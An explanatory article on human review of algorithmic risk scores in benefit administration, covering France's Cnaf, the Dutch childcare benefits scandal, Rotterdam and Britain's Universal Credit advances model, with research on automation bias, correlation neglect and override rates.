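# Human review of automated risk scores when the underlying inputs are hidden

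## What a reviewer sees and how review can fail

In human review of automated risk scores, a computer model rates a person or a claim and an official then decides what to do about it. Governments use this process to choose which benefit claims to investigate, which families a social worker should visit, which visa applications need a closer look and which offenders to supervise most strictly. The score is a number or category meant to show how likely the person or claim is to be fraudulent, dangerous or in danger. Agencies that use such scores usually answer critics by saying that the official makes the final decision and can therefore correct the model's mistakes, but the official's ability to do so depends a good deal on what they see. Many reviewers get a score or a warning without the facts behind it, and some do not know that a model picked the case.

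### From a claim to a decision

Cnaf, the agency that runs France's family benefits, pays 13.8 million households a month, largely based on what they declare about their income, work and family. The rules are complicated, and people get their declarations wrong. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the model the agency has used since January 2026 to help choose which households to check, in enough detail to follow a claim through it.

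For example, a couple might receive the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low wages, have one partner without a job, and live with their 20-year-old child. The model calculates their score from inputs like these, each with a weight that sets how much it counts. Until March 2027, Cnaf is running two formulas side by side, one with 17 inputs for the months before the state began to pre-fill income declarations and one with 11 for the months since. In the 17-input formula, all three facts raise the couple's score, other things being equal. An income above one and a half times the minimum wage would lower it.

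The arithmetic is a logistic regression, and it is simplest to follow in odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The model multiplies each input *x* by its weight *b*, adds the results to a constant, and treats the total as the logarithm of the odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₇*x*₁₇

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so an input with a weight of 1.1 (a figure invented for illustration) multiplies the odds by about three.

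Cnaf's statisticians fitted the weights to 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked. In 18% of them, the inspectors had found what the model is built to predict, an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. The French score therefore estimates the risk of error rather than fraud, which requires intent.

In the simplest arrangement, an agency sets a threshold and flags any case whose score passes it for a reviewer, who decides or recommends what happens next. At Cnaf, the reviewer is an inspector. According to the agency's press file, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), inspectors use the scores among other information, and the decision to open a check "remains human". Inspectors may also consider factors such as the route of the day's home visits. In 2024, under the previous model, scores led to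 166,000 checks, a third of them in person and the rest on documents. Officials classed 7% of those checks as fraud.

The claim that "a human decides" can refer to two decisions, and people who make it do not always specify which. The first is whether to open a check. The second comes at the end of the check, when the inspector has seen payslips or a living room and decides whether the couple owe money. By then, the inspector has facts that were not used in the score. Someone with only the flag and the existing file has mostly the same records the model used, so it is harder to see what they could correct. Cnaf's own ethics committee raised a similar concern in November 2025. According to its minutes, the committee treated the human's room for manoeuvre as the central question and warned that the score may prove decisive even where a person intervenes.

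### What an agency can hide, and why

An agency can hide four things from a reviewer. It can hide that a score exists, so that a flagged claim looks like any other. This is blind review, and British officials who check advance payments of Universal Credit work this way. The agency can disclose that there is a score but hide its value, so the reviewer knows that a claim passed the threshold but not by how much. It can show the value but hide the inputs. Or it can list the inputs but hide their weights, so the reviewer might know that a partner's unemployment counted but not how much. Agencies combine these approaches. In the Dutch childcare benefits model, for instance, officials received the flag without any reason for it.

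Publishing a formula does not fully solve the problem either. Cnaf has now put the inputs, weights and code of its 2026 model online, where an inspector can read them like anyone else. But reading them is different from seeing on a screen that, for this couple, their 20-year-old child raised the score above the threshold.

Agencies tend to justify secrecy by arguing that claimants who know what raises the score will leave it out of their declarations. The Dutch government defended this kind of secrecy in court in the case of SyRI, a program that searched personal data for likely tax and benefit fraud. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the government refused to give meaningful information about how the system drew its inferences, and that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide the risk model and ordered them to stop using SyRI. The concern about claimants gaming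 the score has some force for inputs they can easily change on a form, but much less for a child's age. It is also an argument for keeping the inputs from the public, so hiding them from the agency's own staff needs a further justification, such as a fear of leaks.

Agencies do not always argue for secrecy consistently. Cnaf published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026. Five days later it filed a brief defending the secrecy of the code in dispute before the court, as La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital-rights group opposing it in the case, pointed out.

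Where a private company built the model, it may treat the formula as a trade secret, and the agency itself may not have it to show. Complexity is another reason, and sometimes a convenient one. La Quadrature du Net quotes the director of a French benefits office who defended the earlier model as neutral on the ground that "no one can explain why a file is targeted". But Cnaf says its new model keeps to logistic regression, which it values for being easy to read. Anyone with the list of weights could probably have explained a given file in a few minutes, so the director's difficulty seems to have come more from a lack of access than from the mathematics.

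The most respectable reason for hiding information from reviewers is to avoid swaying them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a formal model in which a recommendation changes a decision-maker's beliefs and also makes going against it less attractive in itself. Such a person follows the recommendation too closely and can decide worse than with no score at all. Withholding intermediate scores, which offer little information, can then improve decisions even though some information is lost. This result supports hiding some scores from some reviewers, but not showing a score while hiding its inputs. That leaves the pressure to follow the score in place and removes the information a reviewer would need to resist it.

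### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias means following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the standard terms "commission error" for acting on a wrong recommendation and "omission error" for failing to act because no recommendation came. A reviewer makes a commission error by stopping an honest couple's payments because of a flag, and an omission error by accepting a forged tenancy agreement because there was no flag.

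*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Their task was very different from work in a benefits office. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates sat one at a time at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a needle entered a red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials. Half the students also had a computer aid that flagged events and indicated which button to press. It gave a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

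Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), although they had accurate instruments in front of them. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and one student followed none.

The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 or 82%, when it was 94%, which suggests that their errors did not come from trusting it too much. The more strongly a student felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the job, the more wrong instructions the student followed (a correlation of 0.66). Aviation Today (2000), reporting on the study, lists this feeling as one of four possible causes, along with saving mental effort, the tendency to make less effort in groups, and deference to the computer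 as an authority. The same article describes professional pilots who received a false engine-fire warning in a more realistic simulator. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, but afterwards wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Over all 100 events, Skitka's report gives the students with the aid an average of 88.7 correct responses, against 83.7 for those without it. The published abstract says that the students without the aid out-performed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. An agency could reasonably accept an aid that introduces new errors but reduces the total, provided the new errors do not keep falling on the same people.

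Researchers have continued to find automation bias in other kinds of work; Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies relevant to modern AI at work. But the students failed to use perfect gauges a few inches from the wrong prompt, whereas a claims reviewer with an unexplained flag and a thin file may have nothing to check the flag against. If that reviewer follows a wrong flag, the word "bias" hardly fits, because the definition requires that evidence was available. Training people to be more vigilant might help the students, but it would do little for the reviewer.

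Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, typically after seeing it err. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where someone could in principle check the answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where every method makes mistakes. By that division, assessing a benefit claim is a diagnostic task, since the couple's child either lives at home or does not, while predicting that a parent will harm a child is a forecast. The same official could plausibly rely too much on automated advice when reviewing benefit claims and dismiss it too readily when assessing the risk of harm to a child.

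Anchoring can influence even a reviewer who doesn't simply defer to the score. A person who sees a number first tends to start from it and adjust too little, so a reviewer who would have put the risk at 10% might settle on 40% after seeing a score of 60%. This can happen even if the score is right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, offers a way to test for such effects by checking whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. This works even when nobody ever learns whether the reviewer or the score was correct.

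Reviewers may also show selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, such as a stereotype about a group. The same admissions paper describes Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges overrode the default to be harsher more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. An average would hide this, because reviewers who seem neither too obedient nor too sceptical overall can still give the benefit of the doubt to one group and not another.

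### Counting the same fact twice

Hidden inputs also cause a kind of mistake that even a careful, unprejudiced reviewer can make. Suppose 5% of claims of a certain type are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 19. A flag triples the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. The reviewer opens the file, notices a recent change of address, and correctly believes from experience that a recent move also triples the odds.

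If the model had no information about the move, the reviewer should multiply again, which gives odds of 9 to 19 and a probability of 9/28, or 32.1%. If the flag already rested on the move, the probability is still 13.6%. The file looks the same either way, so a reviewer who cannot see the inputs has to guess, and will naturally guess that the move is new information. If that guess is wrong, the reviewer would expect 321 frauds among 1,000 claims like this one when there are 136. The opposite guess is no safer, because a reviewer who assumes the model already took everything into account will ignore real evidence when it did not.

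The reviewer also needs to know how the inputs are weighted. Suppose the model included the move but gave it half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale, and the rest of the flag came from unrelated facts. The flag then contains a factor of √3 for the move instead of 3. Multiplying by the missing √3 gives the correct odds of 3 × √3 (about 5.2) to 19, or 21.5%. A list of inputs would show that the model included the move, but not that it gave the move too little weight.

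Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as taking agreement between two sources for independent corroboration. A flag and a suspicious file feel like independent corroboration to a reviewer when they point the same way. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models the mistake with a person and a machine that each hold pieces of evidence and share some of them. In the model, a more capable machine can make the person less accurate when most of the evidence is shared, because there is more to double-count. Some distrust of the machine can offset the error. An agency that persuades its reviewers to trust the score more while leaving the inputs hidden might therefore make their decisions worse.

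Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predicted probabilities. The radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. They also gave it too little weight. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses did improve on average when they were given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

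Evidence is mixed on whether telling reviewers what the model uses helps them. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products. They tended to blend their own figure with the algorithm's in a fixed proportion, whether or not they knew something it lacked. In a second experiment, people who learned which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it worked, made 25% less prediction error. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 664 people guessing house prices. Prompts about what the model could not observe changed how participants combined the information but did not improve their accuracy, and inexperienced participants who got the message only in training did worse. Neither study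 tested officials or cases where the people being assessed might lie on forms. Knowing the inputs seems to make it possible for reviewers to combine the model's output with their own information correctly, but does not ensure that they will.

Cnaf's published list of model inputs does not include a change of address, so a French inspector who has read it knows that the model did not count a move directly. The score may still partly reflect the move, because a move can coincide with something the model does use, such as a change in a child's student housing.

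### What an override rate leaves out

An override is a decision that goes against the recommendation of a score or tool, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. By itself, the rate is weak evidence that reviewers think for themselves, though agencies like to cite it as proof.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and reviewers override 50 of the flags. The override rate is 5%, but what the review achieved depends on how many of those 50 flags were wrong.

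| The 50 overrides fall on | Wrong flags caught | Share of the 300 | Correct flags dismissed | Wrong flags among the 950 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong flags only | 50 | 17% | 0 | 250 (26%) |
| flags at random | 15 | 5% | 35 | 285 (30%) |
| correct flags only | 0 | 0% | 50 | 300 (32%) |

Suppose a system produces 1,000 flags, 300 of them wrong, and reviewers override 50. If every override is correct, 250 wrong flags still get through. If reviewers pick at random, they dismiss on average 15 wrong flags and 35 correct ones, so 30% of the remaining flags are still wrong. A higher override rate would not show that reviewers can identify errors, because 500 random overrides would, on average, dismiss half the wrong flags and half the correct ones.

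Telling these situations apart requires knowing which flags were wrong, and agencies often don't know. When a reviewer dismisses a flag, there is usually no investigation, so no one learns whether the dismissal was right. The meaning of "wrong" also has to be clear. If a French check turns up €900 of honest overpayment, the flag was correct as a prediction of error but wrong as a suspicion of fraud. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that an official may have good reason to set aside an accurate score, such as a recent investigation. They could judge overrides at an American child-welfare hotline because a technical fault had put some incorrect scores on the screen, and the correct ones could be worked out afterwards.

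Few agencies have such an accident to study, but they can send reviewers control-group referrals, which are cases chosen at random instead of by score, and make them look like flagged cases. If reviewers confirm 95% of both groups, they are responding to the flag rather than the contents of the file. Cnaf already draws 6,000 files a year at random to measure how common errors are. Those checks could test its inspectors as well as its model, provided the inspectors could not tell which files were drawn at random.

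## Dutch childcare benefits: a flag without a reason

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. During the 2010s the tax authority, which ran the scheme, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and drove some of them into bankruptcy. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. A high risk score was one way a parent could come under suspicion, and the officials who checked the highest-scoring claims could not see what the score was based on. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats this opaque model as a cause of discrimination and of the authority's lack of accountability. It also describes the model as a small part of the scandal, though how small is still disputed.

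The benefit's design made mistakes expensive for families. The state pays in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and adjusts the amount afterwards. Parents on low incomes can get up to 96% of their childcare costs, and parents on high incomes about a third. The poorest families therefore receive the most and have the most to repay if an official decides against them.

### How a claim reached the top of the list

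The tax authority's benefits office introduced its risk classification model in April 2013. At the time, Dutch politicians were preoccupied with the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The office ran the model every month on claims for childcare and rent benefit until November 2019, when it moved the reviewers to work through a backlog of objections and complaints.

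Much of what is known about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator. Before each monthly payment, the model compared new claims and changes to existing ones with past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It used several dozen inputs, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. A scorecard assigned points to each input, and the total produced a score between 0 and 1. Claims that more closely resembled the incorrect examples received higher scores.

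The average claim scored 0.05 and more than 90% scored below 0.2, according to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits. An employee told the regulator that the 100 highest-scoring claims went to reviewers. The office said that reviewers checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. It later counted 26,054 reviews of childcare claims from 2014 to 2019, or about 370 a month (*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*). Neither description fits these totals very well. The number of reviews depended on how many reviewers were free, so the same score could lead to a check in one month and not in another.

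The model was "self-learning" in that staff regularly retrained it on new examples, which changed its weights. Some examples were randomly chosen claims, and others were claims that the model had flagged and reviewers had then decided. The reviewers' decisions on flagged claims therefore became training labels. If a reviewer rejected a claim over one unpaid bill, it was added to the training data as an incorrect claim, and similar families could score higher next time.

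One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Parents with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. According to the Staatssecretaris, the office included this input because of the Bulgarian case and because staff had found more errors in claims by foreigners. Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, since a foreign parent has to be living in the country lawfully, but the model had no input for residence status. The regulator concluded that the office had broken data protection law and discriminated. In a later letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) stressed that nationality alone could never get a claim selected.

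The people the model picked out were also unusual in other ways. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis from April 2022, compares the childcare benefit claimants whom reviewers checked between 2015 and 2019 with all recipients.

| | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Average yearly income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
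| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Years since the applicant's citizen number became active (median) | 2 | 28 |
| Monthly hours of work needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |

Part of the income gap exists because low earners get larger payments and so risk larger repayments. The age of the citizen number was a separate input. According to the office's paperwork, its purpose was to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands, so it partly stood in for nationality.

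The office dropped nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. This seems to have made little difference to which parents scored highest. In one month of 2019, 21.2% of the 1,000 highest-scoring parents did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest.

### What the reviewer had to go on

The tax authority told the regulator that the reviewer "does not know why the system selects a case". The State Secretary added that reviewers did not know the score either. They did know that the system had picked the claim, and the office registered these cases under the heading "high risk", so the review was not quite blind. A reviewer who saw that heading had reason to suspect the claim without knowing what might be wrong with it.

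The office could have told them, because there was a scorecard for each month with the points for each input. On the card for May 2018, for example, the two possible values of the nationality input were worth 8 points and −1. The Staatssecretaris argued in a second letter that nobody could work out how much a given input had raised scores over the years, since the inputs affected one another and the weights kept changing, but that argument concerned the whole period rather than a single month.

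Reviewers had other evidence. They could check what the parent had entered, phone the parent or the nursery, ask for documents, or invite the parent to the office. The model's hidden inputs included the parent's nationality, but reviewers could still see it on the screen because it was relevant to entitlement.

Reviewers had to decide whether the claim met the legal conditions, such as whether the parent worked enough hours and had paid their own share of the bill. Counting a fact twice matters less when the question is whether a receipt exists, but an unexplained flag could still affect the parts of the job left to the reviewer's judgement. According to the second letter, from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), reviewers chose between asking for a few documents and asking for complete evidence over a longer period. A reviewer who knew that the distance to the nursery had raised the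 score could have asked about that and closed the file. A reviewer who didn't know why the claim was flagged would probably be more inclined to ask for everything.

Reviewers stopped the benefit in 39% of the 26,054 childcare cases and lowered it in 24%. They left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%, so they did not treat every flag as proof. Many of the decisions to stop or lower a benefit are weak evidence that the claim was wrong, so their combined 63% share is not a reliable measure of the model's success rate.

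*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, includes a sample of 100 flagged childcare claims that reviewers had stopped. The reviewers had sent 92 letters asking for information. Of these, 88 got no reply or an incomplete one, and the reviewers sent a reminder in only six of those 88 cases. By law, the office had to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping a benefit. The state secretary also admitted that parents lost money when the office failed to record documents properly. A "confirmed" error might therefore mean that the claim was false, that the parent never opened the letter, or that the office mislaid the parent's documents. The office could then use any of these cases to train the model.

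The same study found no sign that reviewers were harsher on claims that the model had flagged. Staff who had never worked on the model's cases read 1,200 flagged files and 1,200 that the office had selected in other ways, with two professors supervising. For childcare, the office had picked the comparison claims because the amounts were high. Reviewers had phoned someone in 96 of the 600 flagged childcare cases and 77 of the 600 others. They had also sent reminders somewhat more often in the flagged cases, though in fewer than a third of those that called for one.

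The two groups differed most in how often reviewers put a mark on a parent's record that sent every future claim or change to manual review. Reviewers added it in 233 of the flagged childcare cases and 186 of the others. The guidelines did not say clearly when to use it. Among claims that reviewers had stopped, they marked 91 of 100 flagged parents and 51 of 100 in the comparison group. Among claims they had left unchanged, they marked 3 flagged parents and 27 in the comparison group. It seems that reviewers who cleared a flagged parent no longer treated the flag as a reason for suspicion, while those who stopped a flagged parent's benefit nearly always arranged for further checks.

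These comparisons are seriously limited because both groups had been picked out as risky, one by a model and one by a simple rule. The study therefore cannot show how reviewers would have treated the same claims without a flag. To learn that, the office would have needed control-group referrals that looked like all the others. The rent comparison was even weaker because many of its cases had only just been through another check. The staff also recorded what reviewers had done without judging whether it was right. The objections hint that some decisions were wrong. Parents contested 67 of the 600 flagged childcare decisions in the sample, and the office conceded 46 of those objections.

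### What a small mistake cost

Amnesty writes that a family's payments were suspended as soon as the model selected them. The Staatssecretaris gives a narrower account, in which existing claimants kept receiving the old amount while the office held back any increase they had requested, and new claimants had to wait for their first payment, sometimes for several months. That wait could put new claimants in financial difficulty.

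The larger losses came from the reviewer's final decision. Until October 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that a missing piece of information, or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, could make the whole claim invalid. The reviewer then stopped the benefit, demanded back what the parent had already received, or both. Flagged childcare claims averaged €9,971 before review, and reviewers cut them by an average of €4,488. In a tenth of cases, they cut the claim by more than €14,000.

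A reviewer could easily clear a correct claim. But a reviewer who found a €50 shortfall and wanted to let the parent keep the rest of the benefit would have gone against the office's reading of the law, whatever the risk score was. The highest administrative court supported that reading. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), a parliamentary inquiry criticised the court for continuing to approve the "all or nothing approach" after its disastrous consequences had become known.

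Some parents then received a further label, "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Amnesty reports that the authority gave this label by default, without any verification, to parents who owed more than €3,000 and whom it had labelled as fraudsters. The state secretary conceded that officials had often given the label too quickly once a debt passed a certain amount, or without enough grounds.

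However, a flag did not automatically lead to the label. Reviewers cut at least 9,046 flagged childcare awards by more than €5,000, but the office recorded the label in 3,085 cases. One reason is that officials considered the label when a parent asked for a personal repayment plan. Another is that cutting an advance award does not always create a debt, because the office may not have paid out all the money yet. For rent benefit, where the sums were smaller, the office recorded the label in 612 of 66,828 cases.

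The tax authority also had a financial reason to reclaim as much as it could, whether or not the accusations were right. Amnesty, citing the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, describes how the authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself through the sums it recovered. It is harder to tell how much of this pressure reached a reviewer deciding a single claim.

Amnesty also says that parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer. In the office's study, however, 441 of 448 first letters clearly stated what information the parent had to send. Both could be true, because a letter can state which payslips to send without explaining what the office suspects, and in these cases the reviewer did not know why the system had picked the claim.

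### A database of suspicions

Alongside the model, the tax authority kept a database of risk signals, FSV by its Dutch initials. Tips and suspicions about benefit fraud went to a reporting desk, where an employee chose which to register. Officials also put about half of the people in the database on a watch list, and the state secretary could not explain why they had listed some and not others. Every claim or change from a person on the watch list went to manual review. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

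Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), analyse the database with methods engineers use to investigate accidents. Several divisions of the tax authority could register and update signals, each by its own standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal, changed it or acted on it. A caseworker who found a parent's name there had no good way to judge whether it came from a finished investigation or an anonymous tip, and did not know whom to ask.

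Enbergs and colleagues also describe a misunderstanding over a tick-box called "1x1". Officials ticked it to show that a person's case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and took it to mean proven fraud, so they refused these people a personal repayment plan. Staff thought they understood the tick, unlike the unexplained score. The error arose in communication between the two ends of the process, even though a person reviewed the file at each.

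The watch list had its own feedback loop. People on it faced more reviews, which gave officials more chances to find something wrong, and until 2019 the authority used data from the list to train and test its risk models. The list had no automatic link to the childcare model, and relatively few parents were both on the list and selected by the model. Of the 20,022 parents the model selected, officials added 521 to the watch list after reviewing them.

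### How much of the harm came from the score

Two parliamentary inquiries examined the wider affair. *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), published in December 2020, concluded that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, according to the Dutch cabinet's later summary. *Blind voor mens en recht*, published in February 2024 by the parliamentary committee of inquiry into fraud policy and public services, concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all been blind to people and to the law.

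According to the benefits office's summary, the 2024 inquiry also found that the model lacked statistically relevant inputs, that nobody had corrected for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The inquiry also found that the office had built the model to find claims with errors but had confused these with fraudulent claims when using it.

The government did not defend the use of nationality. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) reminded parliament in another letter that the ministry had endorsed the regulator's conclusions in July 2020. The government argued that the model only selected claims, that an official always decided on the benefit, and that strict law then caused the harm. The regulator's findings are partly compatible with this. It found discrimination in how the office selected claims and searched for organised fraud, but this does not establish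 that reviewers ended benefits because a parent was foreign. The 2024 study found no mention of nationality in any of its 2,400 files, but this is weak reassurance because a reviewer influenced by a parent's nationality would have had little reason to write it down.

Many parents came under suspicion without the model being used. From 2013 a special team investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud, and the benefits office could then review all the parents who used an agency. These group investigations relied on tips and database searches, and in two of them officials requested the details of every claimant with a particular nationality. The state secretary told parliament that the model had played no part in these investigations, but four months later a new state secretary corrected this. The office had added risk scores to the assessments of a screening team that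 helped to start such investigations. The team could pass the scores on to investigators, although the office withheld them from its ordinary reviewers.

By January 2024, the Dutch compensation agency had recognised 4,451 of the 20,022 people whom the model selected over childcare benefit, or 22%, as victims of the scandal. This overlap is the closest thing to a measure of the harm, but it could be too high or too low. Some of the 4,451 may have lost their money through a group investigation, and some parents who were wronged after a flag may never have applied for compensation.

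In the 2024 study, leaving aside a group that the office had chosen because they were victims, 146 of 500 parents flagged by the model had been recognised as victims, as had 145 of 500 whom the office had selected because their benefit was high. The office had picked equal numbers of stopped, lowered, unchanged and raised claims for both groups, so these figures cannot show that the two selection methods were equally harmful overall. They do suggest that, among parents whose reviews had the same outcome, the selection method made little difference to whether they were recognised as victims.

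On this evidence, the score mainly affected which parents faced the rules, and it selected poor single parents far more often than others. The rules and the missing reminders explain most of what happened next. Showing reviewers the inputs would not have helped a parent with an unpaid bill. But the reviewers who met the families did not know which inputs the model used, and the data specialists who knew did not meet the families. The April 2022 analysis recommended regular feedback between the two groups, along with random samples or control groups. If reviewers had been able to see the inputs, they might have noticed well before 2019 that poor single parents kept appearing at the top of the list.

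### Rent benefit and Rotterdam

The scandal led to closer scrutiny of other Dutch systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine algorithms it examined, all in use at the time, met all the basic requirements. One of the nine handled rent benefit. If an application clearly meets all the conditions, the system pays out automatically. Otherwise, an official reviews it. This gives the official a more specific question to answer than a high risk score does, provided they can see which condition caused the problem.

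The auditors also found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Such an agency cannot be sure what its reviewers see, even if it has procedures governing access. But the auditors warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. At the end of 2024, the benefits office was testing a new model for selecting rent benefit claims.

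Rotterdam used a score to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that the city's model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and neighbourhood. Between 2017 and 2021, officials ranked every recipient by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The childcare model scored new claims and changes, whereas a person in Rotterdam could move up the list without applying for anything.

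Human judgement also entered the process earlier in Rotterdam, because the inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments of recipients. An investigator who read a colleague's poor opinion of a recipient in the file could easily have counted it twice, because it was already an input to the score. Rotterdam suspended the system in mid-2021.

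## Universal Credit advances in Britain: reviewers who are not told about the score

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides more from its reviewers than the Dutch benefits office did, and it presents this as a safeguard for claimants. Dutch reviewers knew that a system had picked the claim, though not why. DWP staff who check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, see no risk rating and are not told that a model picked the case. The department also sends them some requests that the model rated low risk. A reviewer who cannot tell which requests were rated high risk should have to judge each one on its evidence.

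An advance helps a new claimant pay bills until the first regular payment arrives. It can be as large as that first payment, and the claimant has to pay it back. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

### How a request reaches a reviewer

DWP used to make claimants attend an appointment and prove their circumstances before it paid an advance. It then let people apply online, and fraudsters took advantage. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the first 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. Since May 2022, the department has used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

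The government's public register of algorithms describes the model in a December 2025 entry, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends details of the claim to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. If the model classes a new request as high risk, a member of staff reviews "all available and relevant information" and approves or declines the advance before any money is paid.

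Most requests never reach a reviewer, and the typical request is paid the same day. When a reviewer approves a high-risk request, the money typically arrives the next day, as it usually does when one of DWP's other fraud controls stops a request. A claimant whose request is declined can appeal or ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end their Universal Credit claim. A wrong referral therefore usually delays an honest claimant's money by about a day if the reviewer corrects it, but otherwise the claimant may have nothing to live on until the first regular payment.

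### What a reviewer can infer from a referral

Hiding the score should prevent several mistakes that reviewers make when they can see it. They cannot anchor on the score or count the same facts twice by adding it to the evidence that produced it. They also do not need courage to approve a request, because they know of no recommendation against it.

But the referral is itself a signal. Most requests go through without review, so a reviewer has reason to suspect the ones that arrive. How much reason depends on the share of referrals that are high risk. Suppose 40% of high-risk requests and 4% of control-group requests deserve refusal (both figures are invented). If nine in ten referrals are high risk, about 36% of all referrals deserve refusal. If half are high risk, the figure is 22%. Reviewers can learn this from a few weeks of work without being told. In the first case, an honest person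 whom DWP picked at random is reviewed by someone who has come to expect fraud in about a third of files.

DWP has not published the mix, but it runs other fraud controls on advances, which makes it harder for a reviewer to guess where a given referral came from. Staff can still read on the government's website that a model sends high-risk requests to reviewers. The blinding can therefore hide the source of an individual referral, but not the model's existence.

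Blinding also has drawbacks. If the score reflects something specific, such as an unusual combination of answers, the reviewer has to find it without help. Reviewers who do not know which cases the model selected cannot tell its designers if it keeps selecting the wrong people. And because reviewers can see the claim itself, one with a prejudice about some group of claimants can still act on that prejudice.

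### Which claimants the model refers

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July 2025, covers requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group of claimants. The referral ratio is the share of the group's requests that the model classed as high risk, divided by the same share in a comparison group. The correct-referral ratio makes the same comparison for the share of high-risk requests that a reviewer then refused. DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

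| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
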